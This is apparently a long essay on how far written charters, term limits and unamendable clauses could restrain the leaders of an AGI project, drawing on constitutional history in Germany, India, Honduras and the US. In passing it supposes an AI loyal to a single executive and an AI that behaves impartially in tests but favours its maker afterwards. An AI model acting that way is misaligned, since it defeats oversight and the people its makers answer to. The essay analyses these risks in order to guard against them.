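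The bright-line rule is the easiest device in the table to adopt. China's leaders have treated clear and vague rules differently. The government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause and has never amended it. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of staying on as president after 2023, the legislature first removed the two-term limit, by 2,958 votes out of 2,964, although hardly anyone was likely to resist him. By the same logic, a charter that says nobody may run the project for more than eight years will be harder to ignore than one that requires the leadership to act responsibly. However, a bright line does little to change *C* or *G*, so it helps mainly while others can still do serious damage.

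### How often written rules have held

Presidential term limits are a good test because the rule is clear and the temptation is large. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 presidential terms that ran out between 2000 and August 2018 in 106 countries with term limits, leaving out some very small countries and a few with unusual arrangements. In 60 cases, about a quarter, they found a serious attempt to get round the limit, usually for the benefit of the sitting president. They counted an attempt only if it involved a formal step, such as a bill or a court case, or concrete action by the president that caused unrest. They sorted the attempts by their main strategy.

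| Strategy | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. The rule did affect behaviour, since every leader found a route that looked legal, but two thirds of them still got what they wanted. Rwanda's constitution gave its term limit special protection, requiring a three-quarters vote in each house and a referendum to change it. Paul Kagame's supporters met both requirements, winning 98.9% of the referendum vote, and he can now stay in office until 2034.

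Resistance the president hadn't expected defeated 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to the parliament buildings. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba withdrew his support for a bill the day before it was due in parliament because he realised it might lose. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that amendment gives opponents something visible to organise around, which fits Weingast's theory. They also note that presidents in autocratic settings easily misjudge their popularity. The leaders of an AGI project could make the same mistake if their staff are afraid to disagree with them.

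Courts did much worse. Colombia's constitutional court was the only national court to stop an attempt, blocking President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts helped in 30% of the successful evasions, and Honduras's court set aside a term limit that the constitution had made unamendable. This is discouraging for founders who plan to rely on a tribunal, though many of those courts answered to the president in practice.

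The figures probably understate how much term limits deter presidents from trying to stay on, since one who expects to fail has no reason to try. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay on, but said he took it no further because he knew it would never succeed. Other presidents may have been ready to retire. The data don't show how many of the 174 who left quietly did so because of the rule.

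Whole constitutions have a poor record too. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton identified 792 new constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006, with an average lifespan of 17 years. They estimate that half last no more than 18 years and only 19% reach 50. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The study generally counts a change as a replacement only if it didn't follow the amendment procedure, so about three quarters of these constitutions ended with somebody going outside the rules for changing them.

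Elkins and colleagues estimated how a constitution's yearly risk of ending varied with events, such as wars and coups, and with features of its text. Defeat in war, coups and even ordinary changes of leader raised the risk. Ratification by the public lowered it in democracies but not in autocracies. Ease of amendment made the biggest difference. A constitution that was easy to amend (one standard deviation above the average) had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one equally far below the average. These are correlations, and countries that can live with flexible rules may be more stable to begin with. There are also exceptions, such as the US Constitution, which is rigid but long-lived. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), a chapter of their later book, the researchers compare it to Jeanne Calment, who was still smoking at 118 and lived to 122.

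These lifespans don't measure how well constitutions restrain leaders. A flexible constitution may last because a leader who dislikes a limit can amend it instead of replacing the whole document. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia did this with their term limits, and all three constitutions survived. Mexico's 1917 constitution also survived, and no president has broken its one-term limit. Founders should want a charter that binds leaders as Mexico's does, but lifespan alone doesn't distinguish Mexico's constitution from the other three.

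The evidence on constitutional rights is weaker still. Levinson cites legal scholar David Law's survey of empirical studies, which together fail to show a strong correlation between formal constitutional rules and what governments do. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared several political rights across countries. Governments tended to show more respect for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a political party, if the constitution protected them. They found no such effect for rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech. Their explanation is that a union or party has the means and the motive to defend the right it depends on. In terms of the compliance condition, a standing organisation raises *p* because its members have already solved much of the coordination problem.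 A charter that gives staff the right to form an independent association may therefore do more than one that gives each employee the right to speak up.

### Leaders who need few people

All of this evidence comes from leaders who needed many other people. A president needs soldiers, tax collectors and a working economy, and mass protest threatens all of them. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe a project that might need hardly anyone. They think that if a large enough intelligence explosion takes the project to superintelligence, it might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy and rapidly build its own army. They call this speculative and say it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is. In that scenario *C* would be close to zero and *G* would be enormous. They warn that a chief executive might then "simply start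 ignoring" the board and the largest shareholders.

The chief executive of a private project does not command an army, as a president who breaks the constitution often does. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a company is less likely than a government to turn into a world government, because its own state starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take it over by force. Evidence from presidents may therefore make written rules look weaker than they would be in a company in the early stages of a capability gap, though it probably makes them look stronger than they would be in a state programme, whose leaders could have both the army and the AI.

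Breaches inside a project will also be harder to see. Any citizen can count the years a president has served, but only a few employees may know which model the leadership is running or for what purpose. So *p* could be low from the start, even for a rule that looks clear on paper. Founders can reduce this problem by choosing rules about things outsiders can check, such as who holds an office or whether an audit appeared on time.

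The charter will also be young, and the forces that Levinson describes, such as habit and investment in the existing rules, take years to build up. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk of replacement stays relatively high for most of a constitution's first 50 years, with peaks at around years 10 and 35. An AGI project's charter might face its hardest test before it is ten years old, when few people have organised their careers or businesses around it.

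How many people the leadership needs depends partly on whom the AI obeys. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the most obvious approach would be to give the project's governing board the final say over its AI systems, including over changes to the document that sets out how they should behave. If the AI is loyal to the chief executive instead, they think autocracy is likely. An AI that refused to carry out a plain breach of the charter would partly restrain the leadership, as reluctant officials and soldiers do in a state, but only while the leadership could not retrain it.

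MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have several governments share control, and they illustrate the benefit with a simple model. Suppose the leader of a democratic country has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses at any given time. If four such leaders would all have to agree before the project could become an autocracy, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' impulses are independent, but they may not be, because a capability gap would tempt all four at once. If they always gave in together, the chance would still be 20%.

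## Do unamendable clauses work?

Presidents who get round their term limits usually do it by amending the constitution, as Versteeg and colleagues found. An unamendable clause, or eternity clause, is meant to close that route. In *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the legal scholar Roznai found such clauses in 17% of constitutions from 1789 to 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. The clauses' popularity is weak evidence that they work. The best evidence comes from a few countries where somebody powerful wanted to change what the clause protected.

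### Germany after Weimar

The Weimar constitution of 1919 allowed the Reichstag, the German parliament, to change any article by a two-thirds vote. In March 1933 Hitler's government used that procedure to pass the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was 444 to 94. Police had already arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the building. But the act had the form of a constitutional amendment, which made it easier for officials and judges to keep obeying the government.

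The drafters of the 1949 Basic Law, West Germany's constitution, responded with Article 79(3). Most amendments need a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament. Article 79(3) rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable and commits Germany to human rights. Article 20 sets up a democratic and social federal state in which all authority comes from the people and the law binds every branch of government.

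Preuss (2019), in *The Eternity Clause*, reports a speculation by the legal scholars Fox and Nolte that an unamendable clause would have forced Hitler to violate the constitution openly, and that he might then have failed. I have some doubts about this, because the Enabling Act contained a limit of its own, and it didn't hold. The act barred the cabinet from abolishing the upper house. In January 1934 a Reichstag with no opposition left passed a second law, which let the cabinet make new constitutional law, and two weeks later the cabinet abolished the upper house. An unamendable clause would have made this illegal, but nobody still in office would have objected. If it could have helped at all, it would have been in early 1933, when the army, the president and the smaller parties could still refuse.

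### What the German court has done with the clause

The Federal Constitutional Court first ruled on Article 79(3) in 1970. A 1968 amendment had let the state intercept mail and phone calls in some security cases without telling the person, and had replaced judicial review with review by a body that parliament appointed. Gözler (2008) explains in *Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments* that the court read Article 79(3) narrowly, as a ban on using legal forms to abolish the constitutional order and create a totalitarian regime. Parliament could modify even basic principles "in a system-immanent manner", meaning roughly in keeping with the system as a whole.

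The court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. But it voided part of the accompanying statute because the statute ruled out telling people about the surveillance even when this could no longer do any harm (European Court of Human Rights, *Klass and Others v. Germany*, 1978). In their dissent, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) argued that the amendment's wording plainly allowed the state to leave people uninformed, and that the majority was wrong to save it by interpretation.

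The court used the same method in 2004, on an amendment that let police bug the homes of people suspected of particularly serious crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* (2004) recognises a core of private life that the state may not enter, however serious the crime. The amendment didn't mention this core, but the court upheld the amendment by reading it together with the guarantee of human dignity, as if the limit were already there. It then found much of the implementing statute unconstitutional and gave parliament until June 2005 to fix it. Police would have to stop listening, for example, when a suspect was alone or with close family and nothing suggested they would discuss a crime.

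Two of the eight judges would have struck down the amendment itself. They argued that judges have to read constitutional amendments literally, because a court that repairs a bad amendment lets parliament gradually weaken what Article 79(3) protects. I think the dissenters were right about the drawback of the majority's method. The clause did limit what the police could do, but anyone who reads only the amendment will think the police have more power than they do. A charter relies on staff and outsiders to recognise a breach, which is harder when its text and its meaning differ.

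In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country could ratify the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers, but only after parliament passed a law giving itself a larger say in future changes to the EU treaties. According to the court's press release, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the eternity guarantee puts the core of the constitution out of reach even of the legislature that can amend the rest. Germany therefore could not, under the Basic Law, join a European federal state or give the EU the power to decide how far its own powers extend.

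An AGI project's charter could borrow the second of these limits. Its members could lend the project specific powers while giving no one, including their own representatives, the authority to let the project set its own mandate.

The court appears never to have struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). Gözler lists five occasions between 1970 and 2004 on which it reviewed the substance of an amendment, including cases about the right to asylum and land seized by the Soviet occupation authorities, and it upheld the amendment each time. It also upheld the amendments that accompanied the Lisbon Treaty (German Bundestag, *The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon*, 2009). In 2024 it accepted an amendment that lets the state withhold public funding from parties that want to overturn the democratic order.

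This record is hard to interpret, partly because no German government since 1949 has seriously tried to abolish democracy. Perhaps German politicians don't propose the amendments that the clause forbids, in which case it works very well. Or perhaps the court reads the clause so narrowly that it would allow almost anything short of dictatorship.

The Czech Constitutional Court has been bolder. In 2009 the two main parties agreed to end a political crisis by passing a one-off constitutional act cutting short the lower house's term. The court struck the act down under the eternity clause, which protects the essentials of a democratic state governed by law. Preuss writes that the ruling surprised everyone and that the court has since backed away from it. An early election that both main parties want is a minor threat to democracy, so the court may have used its authority on the wrong case.

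The Basic Law also provides for its own replacement. Under Article 146, it ceases to apply on the day that a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. Niedobitek (2009) notes in *Lisbon* that, in the court's view, the German people would have to take this route to give up their sovereignty. The court left open whether even a new constitution would have to respect human dignity. An AGI project's founders can't prevent wholesale replacement of their charter either, and a later section covers how leaders might exploit this. But the founders can decide who would have to agree to a replacement, and Article 146 is a good model because it leaves the choice to the people, whom politicians are supposed to serve.

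### India: an unwritten clause against a prime minister

India's constitution has no eternity clause, but in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973) the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that Parliament could not use its amending power to destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Roznai traces part of the idea to the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who argued that an amending body, "however verbally unlimited its power", cannot change the pillars that support its own authority. Justice H.R. Khanna quoted Conrad's sentence word for word. The government reacted within days by passing over three senior judges from the majority and appointing A.N. Ray, who had dissented, as chief justice.

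The doctrine was tested two years later, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi badly needed an amendment. In June 1975 a High Court found that she had broken election law in her 1971 campaign, voided her election and barred her from elected office for six years. Within two weeks her government declared an Emergency, jailed opposition leaders and censored the press. In August, Parliament amended the constitution to take disputes over a prime minister's election away from the ordinary courts and to declare that hers was valid.

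In November the Supreme Court struck down the clause that validated Gandhi's election, even though her government had promoted the chief justice and she controlled the emergency then in force. But she lost nothing, because Parliament had also changed the election law retrospectively, and the same judges upheld her election under the new version. In 1976, when the government had more at stake, the court gave way and held by four votes to one that people the government had detained could not ask a court to review their detention. The government then passed over Khanna, the only dissenter, for chief justice.

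Parliament went further at the end of 1976 and declared that no court could question any amendment. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), after Gandhi had lost one election and won another, and her government lived with the ruling. I find the Indian record moderately encouraging, since the doctrine survived a leader who wanted to be rid of it. It survived partly because the court avoided a direct fight with her while she was strongest, and because she chose to hold an election in 1977 and accepted her defeat. An AGI project's leaders may never face an equivalent election.

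### Honduras: a strict clause that failed twice

Few founders could write a harsher entrenchment clause than the one in Honduras's 1982 constitution. The constitution barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again, and Article 374 made this ban unamendable. Under Article 239, any official who proposed changing the ban, or supported such a proposal, would immediately lose office and be barred from public posts for ten years.

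In 2009 Honduran President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding poll on whether to hold a vote on convening an assembly to write a new constitution. He denied that he wanted another term, but his opponents didn't believe him. The courts declared the poll illegal, but he kept preparing for it. On 28 June soldiers seized him at home and flew him to Costa Rica, and Congress replaced him with its own leader, Roberto Micheletti. Defenders of the removal argued that Zelaya had automatically forfeited his office under Article 239. But no court had tried him, and the same constitution forbade the state to expel its citizens. The UN General Assembly condemned the removal as a coup.

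The ban on re-election later failed. In 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, removed four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In 2015, when Hernández was president, the new chamber ruled that the ban could not apply, partly because it violated the rights to stand for office and to speak freely. Hernández, whose party had supported the removal of Zelaya, won a second term in 2017, in an election so irregular that the Organization of American States called for a new one.

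In 2015 the clause was worded well enough that nobody could lawfully amend it, so the people who wanted it gone went to the judges, most of whom they had already chosen. Versteeg and colleagues' figures suggest that going to court usually works.

The 2009 episode also shows a risk of automatic penalties. If an AGI project's charter automatically removed any director who proposed weakening its safety rules, a faction could accuse a rival of doing so and lock him out of the building the same day. Unless an independent tribunal first decides whether the director made the proposal, the penalty falls on whoever has less control over the guards and the computer accounts.

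### Why amending power might have limits

Courts that strike down amendments need to explain how an amendment can be unconstitutional when its purpose is to change the constitution. Roznai answers by distinguishing two powers. The people who found a constitution exercise what he calls primary constituent power, the power to create a constitutional order. The body that amends the constitution holds only a secondary power, which those people delegated to it.

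Roznai compares the amending body to a trustee, who controls property but must follow the terms of the trust. If those terms bar amendments on a subject, an amendment on that subject is invalid, even though it is newer than the clause it contradicts, because the clause comes from a higher authority. Gözler, who disagrees with Roznai on much else, accepts that written limits are binding. He sees no legal difference between checking whether an amendment received enough votes and checking whether it touches a protected article.

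Roznai and Gözler disagree about unwritten limits. Roznai argues that a delegated power to amend can never include a power to destroy the constitution or replace its basic principles, so the Indian court was right. Gözler replies that without a written limit a court has no standard to apply, and that scholars have invented the unwritten ones. Founders can largely avoid this dispute by writing down what they want to protect. A court might still find unwritten limits, as Slovakia's did in 2019 when it struck down an amendment even though the Slovak constitution has no eternity clause. Slovakia's parliament responded the next year by removing the court's power to review such amendments.

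Two practical rules follow from the theory:

- **Only founders can create an unamendable clause.** A body with amending power can undo whatever that same power has done. On this view, a project's board could not pass a policy in year five and declare it eternal.
- **The clause should protect itself.** Portugal's constitution of 1976 put several principles beyond amendment, including collective ownership of the means of production, but did not explicitly protect the list. In 1989 parliament amended the list and dropped that principle, and nobody asked the court to review the change. Roznai would treat every such list as implicitly protecting itself, but he advises drafters to say so expressly, as New South Wales did in section 7A.

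The theory is harder to apply to a company than to a country. In Roznai's account, limits on the amending body don't amount to tyranny because the people can always make a new constitution. The founders of an AGI company are a handful of people who may also be its leaders. If they count as the higher authority, they can presumably refound the project whenever they like, so the clause binds nobody while they run it. The theory works better for a treaty among several governments, because the governments that delegate the power are distinct from the managers who receive it. A company could get closer to this by making a wider group, including people who hold no office in it, party to its charter from the start.

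### The dead hand and other objections

Thomas Paine, in *Rights of Man* (1791), denounced the "presumption of governing beyond the grave", and critics of unamendable clauses still argue that people who died or left the project long ago should not overrule those who have to live with the result. Roznai's chapter in the essay collection *An Unamendable Constitution* (2018) uses the word "necrocracy" for this worry.

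Founders can be terribly wrong, and an unamendable clause could make their mistakes permanent. Roznai cites the Corwin Amendment of 1861, an attempt to protect slavery in the American states forever. Congress approved it, but too few states ratified it. An AGI project's founders might make a comparable mistake about, for example, the moral status of digital minds.

The standard reply to the dead-hand objection is that the living can still replace the constitution, and that a clause protecting elections and basic rights helps them do so. This reply works for Article 79(3) but not for the Corwin Amendment. In an AGI project, I would look at whom the clause restrains. If it stops a few leaders from removing their overseers, it restrains people who would otherwise have power over everybody else. If it stops a government or the public from taking control away from the founders, it lets the founders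 bind everyone else, though they are the people a charter should restrain.

Other critics worry about handing so much power to judges. Niedobitek complains that the Lisbon judgment shows that the court mistrusts the federal government and is trying to secure the last word for itself. In a clearer case, India's Supreme Court used the basic-structure doctrine in 2015 to strike down an amendment that would have given politicians and other outsiders a role in choosing senior judges, a choice that senior judges largely control. Roznai replies that the court only returns the decision to the people, who can make a new constitution. That is true in principle, but a country is unlikely to write a new constitution to change how it appoints its judges.

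*Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* (Suteu 2017) examines countries emerging from war or dictatorship, where drafters use eternity clauses to safeguard a political deal. The protected items range from human rights to the form of the state and its official religion, with some constitutions entrenching Islam and others secularism. An eternity clause can therefore preserve whatever the strongest parties wanted at the time, and calling the result a fundamental value makes it harder to question. Suteu compares such clauses with alternatives such as sunset clauses and putting off hard choices, which may suit founders who are still unsure what they want. Roznai concedes that many eternity clauses come from compromise, and his theory makes those binding too. The best precaution for a charter is to make only a few clauses unamendable.

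Another objection is that unamendable clauses don't do much. Suteu points to Ukraine, whose constitution forbids amendments that would violate its territorial integrity. The clause didn't stop Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014, but it never bound Russia, so it would be unfair to expect more from it. Roznai's modest defence is that even a clause politicians can eventually remove forces them to debate the subject in public and may make them hesitate.

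In the compliance condition, an unamendable clause mostly raises *p*, the chance that others act together, because leaders who want to change the rule have to break the charter or find a friendly interpreter. It has little effect on *G* or *C*. Critics add that a clause with no lawful way around it may provoke people to use force, and an outlet like Article 146 reduces that risk.

### The court that a charter would need

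In Germany, India and Honduras, what became of the protected rule depended heavily on who sat on the court and whether others would act on its decisions. A founding text can also restrict the court's role. Gözler notes that Turkey's 1982 constitution makes its first three articles unamendable but bars the constitutional court from reviewing the substance of amendments, which leaves parliament to judge its own compliance. Despite this bar, the court struck down an amendment on headscarves in 2008. Acar (2019) reports in *A View on the Future of Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments* that the court later declined to review an amendment that removed legislators' immunity from prosecution.

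An AGI charter with an unamendable clause therefore needs a court, or an arbitration panel that does the same job, whose members the leadership cannot appoint or remove. Several outside bodies could each appoint some of the judges to single long terms. The unamendable clause should also protect the court's size, budget and authority to review amendments, since governments in India, Honduras and Slovakia attacked one or more of these. But someone has to be able to correct a bad court. That power could go to the founding governments acting together, or to a large majority of the bodies that appoint the judges, as long as the leadership has no vote.

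Preventing the leaders from ignoring the court is harder. An ordinary company obeys judges partly because other people do. If a Delaware court rules that an amendment to a company's certificate is void, banks, investors and buyers will treat it as void, and directors who act on it anyway risk personal liability. Founders can add to this pressure by writing contracts that require the project's chip suppliers and data-centre operators to suspend service if the court finds a breach. Those contracts would have force while the project buys its chips and electricity from others. Once it can make its own, the court would need help from a state that can still shut the project down.

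## Should a charter protect its procedures or its goals?

Founders who want only a few unamendable clauses have to choose whether those clauses protect procedures or goals. Procedures are the rules on who decides, by what vote, with what reporting and with what review afterwards, such as "The board elects the head of the project every four years." Goals are what the project is for and what it must never do, so a ban such as "The project must not build weapons" counts as a goal here. Lawyers call these two kinds of protection procedural and substantive entrenchment.

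### The case for procedures alone

*Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (Ely, 1978), which became part of the book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), argues that the US Constitution is overwhelmingly about process and leaves most choices of value to elected politicians. Ely wants judges to respect that division, and compares them to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage but not because the wrong team has scored. On his account, the political process malfunctions when people in power block the channels through which others could replace them, or when a majority keeps favouring itself at the expense of a minority whose support it doesn't need.

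The founders of an AGI project have good reasons to protect procedures rather than goals. Their ignorance of the future is a bigger problem for goals than for procedures. Ely quotes the legal philosopher Lon Fuller on the "obvious unwisdom of trying to solve tomorrow's problems today". The founders may also disagree about which goals are good, but they can still agree on a voting rule, and if a vote turns out badly, a later vote may be able to reverse it.

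Stephen Holmes adds that settled rules give a group abilities it would otherwise lack. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) summarises his argument that people can't act together until they have settled how to decide, and can't settle anything else while the decision procedure is in dispute. St. John's review of Holmes's *Passions and Constraint* (1995) traces the idea to Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century defender of absolute monarchy, who advised the French king to limit his own power in order to increase it. A king who stopped trying to punish heretics, for example, would provoke fewer rebellions.

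Similarly, if nine governments ran an AGI project and each could reopen the voting rule whenever it lost, they would never decide whether to train the next model. Rules can also help in a crisis. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, Holmes thinks established protocols give officials an artificial "cool head" when they have to choose fast.

Jeremy Waldron objects that settling a procedure isn't really precommitment, because any decision the procedure allows is valid, whatever its content. Kis replies that some procedures are more likely than others to allow good decisions, so a group that adopts a better one does rule out some bad decisions, even though nobody can list them beforehand. This is a fair defence of good procedures, but they only improve the odds of good decisions. Founders who fear one particular outcome, such as a chief executive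 with a private army of AIs, may want a stronger safeguard against it.

### What Americans tried to protect

Article V of the US Constitution contains two exceptions to its amendment procedure. Until 1808, no amendment could change the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. The other exception, which has no end date, is that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

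The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress banned it from 1 January of that year. The Constitution's rule that every state has equal votes in the Senate is still in force. The largest state had about a dozen times as many people as the smallest in 1790, and nearly 70 times as many in 2020. The rule is purely procedural, yet it has fixed a distribution of power for more than two centuries, and each state that benefits can refuse to give it up. This is a problem for the view that protecting procedures keeps errors correctable, because a flaw in the voting rules may prevent people from using those rules to fix it, as they could with an ordinary policy.

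The Corwin Amendment, an 1861 attempt to protect slavery, would have barred any amendment giving Congress the power to "abolish or interfere" with the states' "domestic institutions". The National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020) gives the votes as 133 to 65 in the House, one more than needed, and 24 to 12 in the Senate, exactly two-thirds. The House voted two days after Thomas Corwin introduced the amendment. So the two-thirds threshold did not stop frightened politicians from trying to entrench a terrible value within a week.

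It isn't clear how well the amendment would have worked. DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site, describes it as an attempt to write an unamendable amendment, but the wording doesn't expressly forbid its own repeal, so opponents of slavery might have repealed it and then passed an abolition amendment. The Civil War came before this could be tested, and in December 1865 the states ratified a Thirteenth Amendment that abolished slavery.

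Prohibition is a milder case. The Eighteenth Amendment of 1919 wrote a ban on the alcohol trade into the Constitution, and the Twenty-first repealed it fourteen years later. Ely argues that this happened because temperance seemed a fundamental value in 1919 and plainly didn't in 1933. The country would have found it much harder to correct its mistake if the drafters had made the ban unamendable, as Corwin tried to do with the protection of slavery.

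Ely concludes that American attempts to freeze values have mostly failed. Some values have lasted because they are obscure, like the ban on punishing a traitor's children, or because they are closely linked to fair trials. Others are so general that nobody objects to them. Values that were both prominent and precise enough to argue about did not survive.

Ely's evidence is weaker than it looks. One of his examples is the right to own a gun, which he thought judges had in effect removed from the Second Amendment, but in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment does protect an individual right. The ban on slavery is prominent and precise, and it has lasted since 1865. Ely's own count of later amendments also weakens his case. Of the eleven that the states ratified between 1913 and 1971, five widened the right to vote and three dealt with presidential terms and succession. It isn't surprising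 that most of them changed procedures, since the framers wrote far more procedures than goals, but the framers did get many of the procedures wrong.

### What a captured procedure can approve

A charter that protects only procedures permits anything that passes the required vote. For example, under the draft treaty in Forethought's note on an international project, a two-thirds vote can amend the treaty or set the limits on the AI's "model spec", the document that describes how the AI should behave. MacAskill wants those limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, but a two-thirds vote could set limits that don't.

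Votes follow equity, except that companies get no votes. The United States would have 52%, the other founding members 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. If companies bought all of it and only voting shares counted towards the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could amend the treaty alone. It could then remove the limit on whom the AI serves, and it is the country most likely to want an AI of its own.

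MacAskill's summary of the proposal closes this gap by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree. The treaty text omits that requirement, apparently through a drafting error, but a leader searching for a lawful route would find the omission. Even with the requirement, six governments under enough pressure could vote the protection away.

Critics of Ely make the deeper objection that no procedure is neutral. Witt (2024), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Process*, recalls the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Mark Tushnet's argument that theories like Ely's contain hidden commitments about substance. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) write of the "collapse" of Ely's distinction between process and substance. Ely anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that one can call participation a value, and argued that it is the value judges are best placed to protect,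 because they don't have to win elections.

The critics are right that founders can't avoid choosing values. The draft treaty, for example, divides half of the 10% for countries in good standing equally among them and the other half in proportion to population. Equal shares favour people in small countries, while shares by population treat people equally but let a few large countries dominate. Combining the two is a reasonable compromise, but it is no more neutral than either alone.

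The distinction between procedures and goals is a matter of degree, but it is still useful for drafting. Two people who disagree about whether votes should be allocated by population can still agree on whether a vote took place, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether the project had benefited humanity.

### Four clauses that founders might want

Anyone proposing to entrench a goal should ask whether a court could tell if someone had breached it, and whether later members could remove a bad clause or add a good one that was left out.

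| Clause | Could a court tell a breach? | Could a mistake be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Benefit of all humanity" | Only in extreme cases | Easily, since its interpreters can reread the words |
| No AI loyal to one person or country | Yes, with a definition and access to training records | If the ban is too strict, yes; if there is no ban, perhaps never |
| A cap on one person's control | Yes for votes and offices, less so for influence | Yes, if the number is adjustable |
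| A duty to preserve later choice | Rarely, unless it becomes a duty to follow set steps | An overly strict duty could stall the project until members relax it |

OpenAI's Charter sets the goal of benefiting all of humanity and states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". (A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests.) Suppose a project creates 1,000 units of wealth, keeps 990, and divides the other 10 among everybody on Earth. Everyone is better off, so the leaders can argue that they have complied, even if they now control the world's economy. By Ely's reckoning, the clause would last for a long time because it is too general for anyone to oppose, but its generality also makes it nearly useless as a limit.

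A general statement of goals can help a judge interpret other clauses, but specific entitlements would do more. An accountant can check compliance with a rule that countries in good standing must receive 10% of the equity, and founders who get the figure wrong will know what to change.

A ban on AI loyal to one person or country is a better candidate for entrenchment, but the charter would need to define loyalty. Under the draft treaty the United States would win most ordinary votes, so an AI that obeyed the board would usually be doing what the United States wanted. A literal ban might therefore outlaw the way the project is normally governed. The drafters could instead forbid any model that follows a person's or country's orders when the charter's procedures haven't authorised them. A court would then need the model's training records, because an AI could behave impartially in tests and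 still favour its maker afterwards.

Omitting the ban is a much worse mistake than making it too strict. If the ban is too strict, the members lose something but can relax it later. Without it, one person who obtains a highly capable, loyal AI may be able to stop anyone from ever adopting the ban.

To limit one person's control, a charter might say that nobody may hold more than 10% of the votes or more than one of the senior offices. A court can count votes and offices, but it would struggle with a chief executive who owns no shares yet decides what the board hears, or with shares that friends and relatives hold on someone's behalf.

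The number chosen for the cap is also a guess. Founders could entrench the existence of a cap and make the number easier to lower than to raise. A faction could still target a rival by lowering the cap to just below the rival's holding, so any new number should take effect only after the next board election.

A duty to preserve later choice comes closest to what worries people about AGI, and it is the hardest to enforce as written. Nobody can take back model weights after releasing them, but a project that waits may also lose options if a rival gets ahead. Almost any important decision closes off some options, so a court applying the duty would have to judge the project's whole strategy.

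A limit on irreversible acts works better as a procedure than as a goal. Before doing something it could not reverse, the leadership would have to publish what the act would make impossible and win a larger majority than usual, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a national project's more serious decisions. A court would then only have to check whether the leadership published the statement and held the vote. Leaders might claim that an act is reversible when it isn't, so the charter should name in advance some acts that always require this procedure, including releasing the model weights and any transfer of control over them.

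### Lock-in

The most serious objection to entrenching goals in an AGI charter is value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future for a very long time with no practical way back. Constitutions can already preserve their authors' errors, which is one reason critics complain of rule by the dead hand. But human officials retire, lose interest and quietly ignore rules that have become absurd. An AI trained to pursue the founders' goals could do none of these things and keep applying every part of those goals, including the parts that rest on a confusion.

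MacAskill lists five aims for an international project, in roughly descending order of importance. Preventing any single country from controlling superintelligence is third, and avoiding the lock-in of major decisions is last. That order seems right, because an entirely open-ended charter would not prevent lock-in. The first faction to capture the procedures could rewrite the project's goals, and it might entrench its own values with fewer scruples than the founders had.

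The members' promise not to train the most advanced models elsewhere would also give the project a monopoly, at least for a while. This may let the project slow down at dangerous moments. But no competitor would expose a mistake in the charter, so the project would have more reason than an ordinary company to leave its positive goals open.

### A few prohibitions and the means of correction

Founders could choose a middle option between protecting only procedures and protecting a full set of goals. They would entrench a few things the project must never do, along with whatever later members need to notice and fix mistakes, and leave the positive goals to ordinary decisions.

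The American ban on slavery is a good model for the prohibitions. People with very different ideas of a good society can accept it because it doesn't prescribe one, and it is precise enough for a court to apply. It also protects the process that Ely cared about, since slaves could take no part in politics. A ban on AI that obeys one person in violation of the charter would have the same merits. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure, though it governs the AI and not the company. It combines a short list of things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize illegitimate control over society, with broader guidance that Anthropic expects to revise. But Anthropic can also rewrite the list, so the list isn't entrenched.

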